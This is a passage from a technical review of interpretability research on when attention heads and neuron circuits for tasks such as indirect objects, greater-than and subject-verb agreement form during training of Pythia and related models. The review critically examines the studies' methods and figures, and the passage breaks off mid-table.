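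As in Bhaskar and colleagues' work, connections outside the circuit carry their activations from the corrupted prompt. On the indirect-object task, the circuit must therefore produce "Mary" while most of the model processes a sentence whose right answer is "John".

They ran this search on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using checkpoints from throughout the 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured the behaviour of the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, but finding circuits in those would have taken too much computation.

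### What the four kinds of head do

Four kinds of attention head are important for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks:

- Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a passage and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely.
- Successor heads make the next item in a series more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11".
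- Name-mover heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output.
- Copy-suppression heads look for earlier tokens that the model already expects to come next, and make them less likely.

Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect-object task because they suppress the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help Pythia models. In Pythia, both names are already likely by the time the heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

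To measure when each kind of head appears, the researchers scored every head in a circuit for each kind of behaviour. For example, they calculated a head's name-mover score by passing the representation of a name through the head's copying weights and checking whether the same name was among the five highest-ranked tokens in the output. They added up the scores of all the heads in the circuit at each checkpoint, then rescaled the totals to compare timing between models.

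### When the heads and behaviours appear

The token counts below are approximate. One thousand Pythia steps correspond to about 2.1 billion tokens.

| What appears | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| Induction heads, in most sizes | Soon after 2 billion |
| Successor heads | At around the same time as induction heads |
| Greater-than behaviour | Immediately after induction heads |
| Name-mover heads | 2 to 8 billion |
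| Copy-suppression heads | Over the same period, but at varying speeds |
| Indirect-object behaviour | Together with name-mover heads or just after them |

All of this happens in the first 3% of training. Tigges and colleagues plot learning curves for pronouns and agreement but don't give token counts for them. Yao and colleagues later studied agreement in Pythia at the level of single neurons.

A larger model learns these tasks faster only up to a point. Models above 70 million weights all learn the pronoun task at about the same rate, and those above 160 million all learn the greater-than task at about the same rate. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learn the indirect-object task fastest, while the two largest learn it at about the pace of Pythia 160M. All sizes except the smallest reach about the same final performance. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar limit on learning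 speed in the accuracy curves for four harder benchmarks, including school science questions.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads set this limit. They are "reasonably sure" that the heads cause the rise in performance, because the heads contribute most of the performance in their circuits and appear during or just before the rise. This is plausible, but their method may overstate how closely the timing matches. At each checkpoint they scored only the heads in that checkpoint's circuit, and they acknowledge that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful. If a head could already copy names at 1 billion tokens but the search left it out of the circuit, their curves would show it appearing later. Scoring every head at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

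The shared training text may also explain the similar timing. Tigges and colleagues point out that all Pythia models see the same data, so a skill is equally common for each of them. Under Nam and colleagues' equation for sparse parity, equal frequency would lead to similar emergence times. A little evidence suggests that the shared order of the text is not responsible. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia 14M, although the seeds differ in their training batches. But this evidence covers only one kind of head in a very small model.

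### Induction heads in three models of about a billion weights

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) determined when induction heads formed in Pythia 1B and two AI2 models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, by examining up to ten checkpoints of each. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

Xu's test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each contains a pair AB and, later, a second A, after which the correct next token is B. A head counts as an induction head if, at the second A, it gives B at least 50 times as much attention as it gives other positions on average. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, Xu applied this test to every head.

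| Model | First checkpoint with at least three induction heads | Checkpoint before it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 billion tokens | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | None available |

These dates look later than those of Tigges and colleagues, but the checkpoints are far apart. In a separate calibration in Xu's paper, the highest induction score in Pythia 1B was already 125 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), well above the threshold of 50. Xu's measurements therefore support a date close to 2 billion tokens for Pythia, which also fits the range of 2 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

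The other two models have too few checkpoints early in training to confirm the date. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when its induction heads are already present. Xu puts the first induction heads in OLMo 1B at about 10 billion tokens, but this is only an upper limit because the previous checkpoint is at 2 billion. Xu did not test for name-mover, copy-suppression or successor heads, so the study doesn't check most of the timing reported in the earlier one. Each of the three models also comes from a single training run.

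Even for one head, the date depends on what the researcher measures. Xu estimated how many independent directions a head's output varies in across the test sequences. For the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 to 27.4 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At 0.54 billion tokens the head still showed no preference for B, and its induction score was only 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens. The number also rises in heads that specialise in other things, so researchers can use it to detect that a head is specialising, but not to identify what it is specialising in.

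An attention pattern can also appear before it affects the model's answers. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that some heads in Pythia already attended strongly to the previous token at step 512, but ablating them did no harm. In OLMo 1B at step 1,000, by contrast, ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy before those heads had developed their later pattern of attending mainly to the first token. Dating a circuit by attention patterns alone can therefore place it too early or too late.

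Attention sinks are heads that give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. In the two AI2 models, they spread long after induction heads had formed. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In OLMoE, the share rose gradually and passed half at 419 billion. Xu concludes that the formation of induction heads and the spread of sinks are separate events. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks and the induction heads appear at the same checkpoint, and the previous checkpoint is too far back to tell which came first.

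### Faithfulness to a model that performs badly

The 80% threshold means little while the full model is close to guessing. Suppose that early in training the full model's gap between "Mary" and "John" is 0.05, a preference of about 51% to 49%. A circuit with a gap of 0.04 is 80% faithful and passes, although both it and the full model are practically guessing. At the end of training, the full model's gap might be 4.0, so an 80% faithful circuit would have a gap of 3.2, which is large enough to identify the indirect object.

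*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia models' accuracy at identifying indirect objects falls well below chance within the first 3,000 training steps and recovers soon afterwards. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the full model's behaviour at the low point would usually choose the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

The threshold is more informative once the full model can do the task. From then on, Tigges and colleagues' circuits keep at least 80% of the model's performance with at most 5% of its connections. They selected each circuit using only the checkpoint it came from, without training the circuit further. So a sparse subnetwork can perform nearly as well as the full model without further training, roughly as soon as the full model has learned the skill. Attribution also trains nothing, so it has less room to create an ability than a mask search does.

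But 80% is at best a near match, and the circuit does not run alone, because the other connections still supply activations from a similar sentence.

### The indirect-object algorithm stays the same

Tigges and colleagues examined the algorithm behind only one of the four tasks, indirect objects. In the finished Pythia 160M, it has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
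2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name-mover heads away from "John" and towards "Mary".
3. The name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while the copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

To find out whether earlier checkpoints use the same steps, they measured each one with path patching. This technique changes the output of some heads and lets the change affect the answer only through a chosen group of later heads. Each step's score is

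score = effect of the heads known to perform the step / effect of all heads that could influence the same point

As an invented example, suppose that changing all the heads before the name-movers reduces the gap by 2.0 through the name-movers, and that changing only the S-inhibition heads reduces it by 1.2. The score for the second step is then 1.2/2.0, or 60%.

The researchers calculated the scores starting once the circuit contained all the necessary kinds of head, using every later checkpoint of Pythia 160M and about a third of the checkpoints of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The score for the third step stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. No score changed sharply when individual heads changed roles.

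This is fairly good evidence of a stable algorithm, because Tigges and colleagues identified the heads again at each checkpoint. A score for a fixed list of heads would have fallen whenever one head replaced another. However, a score of 50% means that half of the effect comes from heads whose role is unknown, and those heads could have changed their role without affecting the score much. The rule for the first step is also lenient, since any head with an above-average score for detecting repetition qualifies.

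All the sizes that learn the task use a similar algorithm, except that the larger models also use duplicate-token heads in the first step and Pythia 160M does not. These heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), induction heads do the same job in this circuit in a different way, so a model can perform the task without duplicate-token heads.

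### The heads that implement it change

Tigges and colleagues followed the heads with the highest scores in Pythia 160M. One head in layer 4, (4,6), began to act as a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, (5,9), lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as another head, (11,0), gained more of it. Performance on the tasks did not fall. Tigges and colleagues think that models may compensate for the loss of a head as backup heads do after an ablation, but they did not test this.

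The name-mover score measures what a head would copy if it attended to a name, not whether it attends to the right one. Induction heads also copy tokens, so they can get a high score too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists head (4,6) as an induction head in Pythia 160M's indirect-object circuit, presumably at the end of training. The head may have changed roles, or it may have been an induction head all along and its copying weights changed.

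Tigges and colleagues measured the overlap between whole circuits with Jaccard similarity, the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 components each and share 15, the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. The researchers compared each circuit with those from earlier checkpoints and smoothed the results. Circuits tended to be more stable in larger models and fluctuated more in the two smallest. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Circuits generally became more similar to their final versions as training went on, though the similarity rose and fell many times.

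Some of these fluctuations may come from the search rather than the model. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that EAP-IG can return substantially different circuits when run repeatedly for the same task. Repeating the search at a single checkpoint with new example sentences would show how much similarity to expect when the model hasn't changed.

Xu's study provides independent evidence of turnover, because it classifies heads by their attention patterns rather than with EAP-IG. The Jaccard similarity between the first induction heads and the final ones was 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, heads joined the circuit but none left. The final circuits contain only three or four heads, so one head can change these numbers a lot. However, the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold.

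Xu also ablated the heads that had lost their induction pattern. In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads had become attention sinks by the end of training. Ablating them when they first formed reduced accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points. Ablating them at the end had no harmful effect, because the model had stopped relying on them.

A change in a head's attention pattern is not enough to show that the head has stopped contributing to a task. The induction score of one head in OLMoE fell from 156 to 1, and Xu's test for induction heads no longer detects it. Ablating it at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points, because it had become a duplicate-token head, which finds the earlier occurrence of a token and so still contributes to induction.

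The models apparently became worse at the artificial random-sequence test during training, which doesn't fit well with Xu's description of the induction ability as stable while the heads change. Accuracy must have been at least 10.2% when the heads formed, because ablating them lowered it by 10.2 percentage points, but it was only about 4% to 5% at the end of training. Some of the turnover may therefore reflect a change in the ability itself. Induction on ordinary text could still have been stable, but Xu did not measure that at each checkpoint.

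### Circuit size and model size

Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLP blocks in each circuit, averaged the counts over all checkpoints and correlated them with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. The team suggests that in larger models more heads share the same role, instead of each head becoming more specialised. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, cites a similar 2025 finding that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate.

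The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, and a correlation across six data points must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task is that high. The averages also include the early checkpoints at which circuits are not meaningful.

Larger models also tend to have more heads. Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 and Pythia 70M has 48, so a circuit could contain more heads in the larger model and still be a smaller share of it. But the number of heads does not always rise with the number of weights. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, fewer than the 144 in Pythia 160M. Comparing circuit size with the total number of heads in each model would help to separate the effect of more heads from the effect of more weights.

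Within a single training run, circuit size sometimes stayed level and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task. Circuit size is also a coarse measure, because an MLP block counts as one component whether the task uses ten of its neurons or thousands. A skill could therefore become concentrated in far fewer neurons without changing the measured size of its circuit.

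## Subject-verb agreement: learned early, made sparse later

Subject-verb agreement became concentrated in far fewer neurons after models had learned it. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons that control the choice of verb in Pythia models. The models learned agreement in the first 2% of training, when it took several hundred neurons to control the verb. Accuracy then stayed high while the number of neurons fell to a few dozen or fewer in most runs. In many runs, a different attention head also came to carry the information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb.

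### The sentences and the models

Yao and colleagues used pairs of sentences about people, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They built the sentences from 16 nouns, six prepositions and three pairs of verbs (is/are, was/were and has/have). They used 400 sentence pairs to search for components and another 192 to test them. The models were Pythia 1B and ten seeds of Pythia 410M, nine of them from PolyPythias.

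The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and a model scores a point only if it ranks the correct verb higher in both. Any rule that ignores the subject, such as bigram prediction or matching the verb to the nearest noun, gives the same answer twice and scores zero.

At steps 256 and 512, all the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, and their accuracy was below 2%. They would have scored about 50% if Yao and colleagues had marked each sentence separately. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten 410M seeds had a median accuracy of 96.9% and a minimum of 88.5%, and Pythia 1B scored 99.0%. The median gap in the 410M models was 3.35, which makes the right verb about 28 times as likely as the wrong one.

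By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to a median of 91.7% in the 410M models and 94.8% in Pythia 1B, although the gap had grown a little. Pythia 1B's remaining errors were on sentences whose second noun differs in number from the subject, like "The key to the cabinets". Yao and colleagues call the decline "somewhat mysterious".

The early date fits other measurements on the same models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and other linguistic information from the activations of Pythia models. In all five sizes they studied, the classifiers' scores began to improve around step 1,000, and most had levelled off by about step 10,000.

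### Counting the neurons that control the verb

To measure the size of the agreement subnetwork, Yao and colleagues looked at the MLP neurons at the subject's position ("key" or "keys"). At each checkpoint they ranked these neurons by their RelP score and then intervened on the top-ranked k together. They define

k50 = the smallest k for which Necessity(C_k) ≥ 50% and Sufficiency(C_k) ≥ 50%

where C_k is the set of the top k neurons. Ablating these neurons therefore removes at least half of the gap, and giving them their activations from the other sentence moves the model at least halfway to the other verb.

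Testing every value of k would take too long, so they tested powers of two and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. For example, if 16 neurons scored 40% on the weaker of the two measures and 32 neurons scored 60%, the estimated k50 would be 2^4.5, or about 23. Small differences in k50 between checkpoints therefore mean little.

The table gives k50 for Pythia 1B, for the eight 410M seeds that trained normally, and for the two outliers:

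| Step | Pythia 1B | Eight normal seeds, median | Eight normal seeds, range | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 345–766 | 491 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 90–319 | 68 | 357 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 29–311 | 35 | 349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14–178 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 9–58 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 6–58 | 30 | 255 |

The 555 neurons in Pythia 1B at step 2,000 were diffuse only in comparison with later in training, since they made up just 0.4% of the model's MLP neurons. By step 18,000, an eighth of the way through training, 21 neurons had the same degree of control.

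The decline was not steady in every run. In Pythia 1B, k50 doubled between steps 18,000 and 50,000. It also rose late in training in seeds 2 and 9, which finished with 48 and 58 neurons. Seed 5 took much longer to become sparse than the other normal seeds and still needed 178 neurons at step 18,000. With a pass mark of 70% instead of 50%, Pythia 1B's count rose again at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this is because the finished model relies more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb, and k50 does not count those neurons.

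### Could the ranking explain the fall?

Yao and colleagues' usual score ignores any effect a neuron has through later MLP blocks. To check whether this omission had produced the fall, they repeated the ranking in Pythia 1B with those effects included.

For this comparison, they added a pool of 1,024 high-ranking neurons to the attention heads and measured how much of the pool's contribution came from its top 16 neurons. At step 2,000, the top 16 supplied 12% of the necessity and 18% of the sufficiency that the whole pool added to the heads. By the end of training, these shares had risen to 52% and 65%. The alternative ranking gave nearly the same figures, with 11% and 16% at step 2,000 and 55% and 66% at the end.

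However, both rankings depend on the same simplified gradient, and the comparison with integrated gradients covers only the final checkpoint. A more exhaustive search might find fewer than 555 neurons at step 2,000, but it would have to find about 25 times fewer to remove the trend, which seems unlikely.

### Which neurons remain

The later, smaller sets consist mostly of neurons from the earlier, larger ones. All 21 neurons in Pythia 1B's set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000. Of these 21, 20 were in the set at step 50,000 and 18 were in the final one. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce.

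Yao and colleagues also looked for neurons that stayed in the set at every checkpoint after step 8,000. In the 410M models, the median seed kept 85% of its smallest set throughout.

The set of neurons changed more just after the models learned agreement. In seed 0, k50 fell from 766 at step 2,000 to 152 at step 5,000, and 44 of those 152 neurons had not been among the earlier 766.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features help with agreement, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The overlap between the sets is consistent with this, but it would also occur if the strongest neurons grew while the weaker ones faded without having helped them develop. Distinguishing between these explanations would require intervening during training, for example by suppressing the neurons that later drop out and checking whether the small circuit still forms.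 Yao and colleagues say they have no explanation for the sparsification. They compare it with grokking, where weight decay may favour the sparser solution, but did not test whether weight decay matters here.

### Loss spikes in seeds 3 and 4

Seeds 3 and 4 had the loss spikes that van der Wal and colleagues reported, and k50 rose sharply in both runs when the loss spiked. In seed 3 this happened at about step 83,000. The model could still do agreement, but controlling it took more neurons. The number then fell to 30 by the end of training. None of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among those 30, so training had apparently rebuilt the mechanism from different neurons.

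Seed 4's spike came at about step 123,000 and damaged the behaviour too. The model relearned agreement but finished with a k50 of 255, and those 255 neurons included only one of the 35 neurons in its set at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues think it ran out of time to become sparse again, but it had about 20,000 steps left, and most normal seeds needed only 16,000 to go from hundreds of neurons to about 20. The low learning rate at the end of a Pythia run may have hindered it more than the number of steps did.

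These two seeds give some evidence that sparsification tends to follow learning, regardless of when the learning happens. The evidence is thin because only seed 3 went through the whole cycle twice. The early counts also would not have been enough to identify the outliers. Seed 4 was slow to become sparse, but so was seed 5, which was not an outlier, and seed 3 was among the fastest.

### A different head takes over

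The subject's number still has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues tested every attention head at that position and scored each by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Three heads matter most in Pythia 1B. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15, which is the last of the model's 16 layers because numbering starts at 0.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
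| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The changeover took tens of thousands of steps, and midway through it all three heads carried part of the signal. The new head, L13 H7, also drew on more of the sentence than L15 H7, which took the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13 H7 took about a third of what it carried from the preposition ("to"), so earlier parts of the model must have already copied the number there.

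To see whether the neurons changed route along with the heads, Yao and colleagues swapped one neuron's activation at a time, then repeated the swap while keeping a head from passing on the change. For a neuron n that comes before a head h,

Routed sufficiency(n → h) = Sufficiency(n) − Sufficiency(n, with h blocked)

If a swap is 6% sufficient normally and 2% sufficient when L13 H7 is blocked, four of the six percentage points go through that head. The same test covered the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions. Early in training, most of the neurons worked through L15 H7. Later many used both heads, and by the final checkpoint most used L13 H7. This shift and the overlap between neuron sets suggest that the model kept many of its number-detecting neurons and changed how their signal reaches the verb.

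The change may have occurred because a head in layer 13 leaves more MLP blocks to process the signal before the model predicts the verb. But the 410M models don't follow a consistent pattern. The leading role moved to an earlier layer in three seeds, to a later layer in two, and to another head in the same layer in one. In the other four, the leading head stayed the same, although the set of three leading heads changed in every run.

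Neuron counts still fell steeply in those four seeds (0, 1, 5 and 7), from 462 to 6 in seed 1. Sparsification therefore does not require a change of leading head, even though the two happened together in Pythia 1B.

### Heads that only look responsible

Yao and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the verb, but researchers often choose heads by where they attend, which can be misleading. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun in 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window.

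A score of 1 means that the model continues the sentence as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 means that it continues as if the window were. The average was 0.94 normally and 0.72 with the heads redirected, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Redirecting the four heads did not have a significantly larger effect on this score than redirecting four random ones. On a second measure, which covers every possible next word, the effect was larger, but the difference was barely significant.

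Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and that their attention pattern is a leftover. They could not check this because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints, so they propose using Pythia. L15 H7 in Pythia 1B would be a good candidate because its effect on agreement shrank from about 50% to 4%. If it still attends to the subject at the end of training, it would be a leftover of the kind they describe. However, their task concerns the word after the verb, so a head could matter for agreement and still have little effect in their test.

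### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues put together a small circuit with three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12, detect plural nouns.
2. L13 H7 carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. Eight neurons there, in layers 14 and 15, raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

The first ten neurons have average activations of 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns but stay close to zero on singular nouns and on words that are not nouns. This part of the circuit therefore represents a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal.

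Of the eight later neurons, three make the right verb more likely and five make it less likely. One of the three is active after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely, and another does the opposite after singular ones. Ablating the five opposing neurons widened the gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them anyway because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism, not the best-performing selection of its parts.

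On the 192 test pairs, the full model's gap is 3.48. Ablating the circuit reduces it to 0.76, and swapping in the circuit's activations from the other sentence takes it to −2.29:

Necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Together, L13 H7 and all of the more than 114,000 MLP neurons at these positions and layers score 83% and 88%, so the 18 neurons add nearly as much as the whole set. The rest of the signal passes through other components, such as L15 H2 and neurons at the preposition.

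Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They started with RelP candidates, added a few neurons found by another method, and cut the resulting 21 neurons to 18 by repeatedly dropping the one that mattered least. They do not claim that the circuit is the smallest or best available, and someone else making similar choices could end up with a different list. They also built it only for the final checkpoint of one model, and the k50 counts came from a fixed procedure, so the circuit's 18 neurons are not the end point of those counts.

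### Other sentences, and an adverb that breaks the circuit

A circuit chosen by hand on one kind of sentence might work only on that kind. Yao and colleagues therefore tested it on three other constructions and on 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia, for which they wrote the versions with the opposite number themselves:

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
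| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with 13 new subject nouns, with 36 new pairs of verbs, and with added adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office". The circuit therefore probably does not depend on the particular words used to find it.

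Swapping the circuit failed in one case. After "The guard near the doctors often", it was only 42% sufficient, and the model still preferred the original verb. The full model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so it must use other components for them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight later neurons work only when the word just before the verb belongs to a noun phrase. If so, the finished model has at least one more set of neurons for turning grammatical number into a verb form, and the 18-neuron circuit is sparse partly because it covers only one kind of context.

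### One direction inside the head

L13 H7 carries a list of 256 numbers to the verb's position. To find out how many of these it needs for agreement, Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction v in that 256-dimensional space so that changing the activations along v alone changes the model's answer. To ablate only this direction, they replaced the head's activations x with

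x′ = x + (⟨x̄, v⟩ − ⟨x, v⟩)v

where x̄ is the average over many sentences and ⟨x, v⟩ is how far x points along v. For a swap, the values from the other sentence take the place of the average.

The single direction, v, was 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than the whole head (67% and 68%). Ablating or swapping the other 255 dimensions made the model favour the right verb slightly more. Because the method trains v to change the verb, a high score for v alone would be weak evidence that the head transmits grammatical number along this direction. The near-zero effect of the other dimensions is better evidence. Three separate training runs of the search gave almost the same scores.

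### Control without a test in isolation

The head accounts for most of the circuit's score. Alone it is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient, and adding the 18 neurons raises these figures to 78% and 83%. Swapping the head's output also swaps the contributions of every neuron that feeds it, including neurons outside the circuit, so the 83% is not evidence that ten subject neurons are enough to supply the head's input.

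Another experiment by Yao and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They left the circuit untouched and replaced the other neurons' activations at the same positions and layers with those from randomly chosen sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, so the replaced neurons had almost no influence on the verb. But their description doesn't make clear whether the head recomputed its output after the replacement or kept its original one. The head must have recomputed its output for the result to show that the ten neurons are sufficient.

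The rest of the model was also working normally in that experiment, including the first MLP block. The researchers left this block out of the circuit because ablating it at the subject's position does general damage. They think the model may use this block to work out whether the noun is singular or plural. If so, the circuit starts with a grammatical number that the model has already computed.

A stricter test, ablating every MLP neuron outside the circuit, is practical. Arora and colleagues did this for their 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, but only in a finished model. The closest result for an early checkpoint is for the pool of 1,024 neurons in Pythia 1B, which together with the attention heads was 89% necessary and 93% sufficient at step 2,000. By then a small share of the model could control nearly all of its choice of verb, but it is unknown whether that share could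 produce the right verb with the other neurons ablated.

### Grammar neurons that settle early

Agreement is only one part of grammar, and a broader class of neurons also seems to settle fairly early. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose pre-activations (values before the nonlinear function) on ordinary text are distributed very differently from a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the Wasserstein distance they use to measure the difference. These neurons produce very different values for nearly identical inputs.

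Many of them do this with negative values. Pythia's nonlinear function, GELU, turns −0.75 into about −0.17 and −3 into about −0.004, so two negative inputs can still produce different outputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the" in this way.

Kong and colleagues set only the negative pre-activations to zero, in the 1% of neurons per layer with the most unusual distributions. They compared this with the same change to a random 1%, and to a much larger group of the most ordinary neurons, big enough to do equal damage to the prediction of general text. The scores are percentages on a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs that test agreement and two other kinds of grammatical dependency, where guessing scores 50%:

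| Model | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons | Ordinary neurons, equal general damage | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On science and common-sense questions, the pattern in Llama was the reverse. Changing the ordinary neurons lowered scores by about 11 points on average, while changing the Wasserstein neurons lowered them by about 4. Together with the first table, this makes it more convincing that the Wasserstein neurons have a special role in grammar. Their role is less clear in Qwen, where they mattered slightly more for the other questions too.

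In Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, these neurons became distinct within about 25,000 steps. Their weights changed faster than average early in training and more slowly than average afterwards. In Pythia 1.4B, setting their negative values to zero harmed grammar more at checkpoints where their distributions were more unusual. The two control groups showed little or no such trend. The model seems to rely on these neurons more as they develop.

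Kong and colleagues picked the neurons at the final checkpoint and traced them back, so the set was fixed. They found that the neurons that end up in this class mostly develop early. This result leaves open whether other neurons served the same function before them.

The timing fits the agreement study, where most of the fall in k50 had happened by step 18,000 and many of the same neurons remained important afterwards. In Pythia 1B, the neurons at the subject had largely settled by then, but L13 H7 kept gaining influence until the end of training. But the two studies may involve different neurons. The ten neurons in the agreement circuit signal a plural with large positive activations, and neither study checked whether any of them are Wasserstein neurons.

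## Python grammar and factual recall: the neurons keep changing

In Pythia 1B, most of the neurons that controlled verb choice at step 18,000 still did so at the end of training. Studies of code and factual recall have often found less persistence. In a model that writes code, the set of neurons that responded most to a piece of Python grammar was still changing after two trillion tokens, although the model had learned the most predictable parts of that grammar in the first 4% of training. The set of neurons most important for recalling facts changed almost completely between checkpoints of one model, but only partly in another.

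### Python constructs and their carriers

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 Python constructs through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. The paper is a single-author preprint about one training run of one model. In neuroscience, "representational drift" means that the brain cells carrying a piece of information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same.

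A construct is one piece of the programming language, such as the keyword `for` or the built-in function `len`. Wilam used 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first 20 are spaced 1,000 steps apart, and each step covers 4.19 million tokens.

For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's average activation on prompts where the construct does its normal job, such as `for` starting a loop, with its average on prompts where the same word appears in a comment, a string or a name. The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest difference relative to their usual variation. OpenCoder has 147,456 MLP neurons, so each construct has 7,373 carriers.

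This method selects neurons by how strongly they respond. A neuron could respond strongly to loops without influencing the model's next prediction, so Wilam also removed the carriers to measure their effect.

### Measuring the same checkpoint twice

Two sets of carriers can differ because the model has changed or because the prompts happened to pick out different neurons. To estimate the effect of the prompts, Wilam generated all of them twice, using the same eight basic examples of each construct but different surrounding code. At a single trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions overlap by about 84%, so about 16% of a set changes with the prompts alone.

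Wilam subtracts this noise from every comparison between checkpoints. For example, if 46% of a construct's carriers drop out between two checkpoints, only 30 percentage points count as change in the model. The correction is probably a little too small, because both versions share the same basic examples and it therefore excludes any noise from the choice of those examples.

### Loss, reliance and membership

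The loss settled first. For 16 of the 169 constructs, Python's grammar fixes or narrows down a later token. After `for x in y`, for example, the next token must be a colon. Wilam tracked 24 series of losses at such positions. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15. From then until the end of training, it fell in none, stayed flat in 20 and rose in four. Where the grammar allows only one token, the final loss was about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the right token.

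The model had not learned everything about these constructs by then. When code inside a loop reuses the name `x`, the model has to predict it from context. The loss at these positions also levelled off, but well above the lowest value a good predictor could reach.

Reliance on the carriers developed more slowly. At three checkpoints, Wilam removed each construct's current carriers and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size:

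| Tokens seen | Median extra loss from removing carriers (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs for which carriers beat the random average | Constructs for which carriers beat all 320 random sets |
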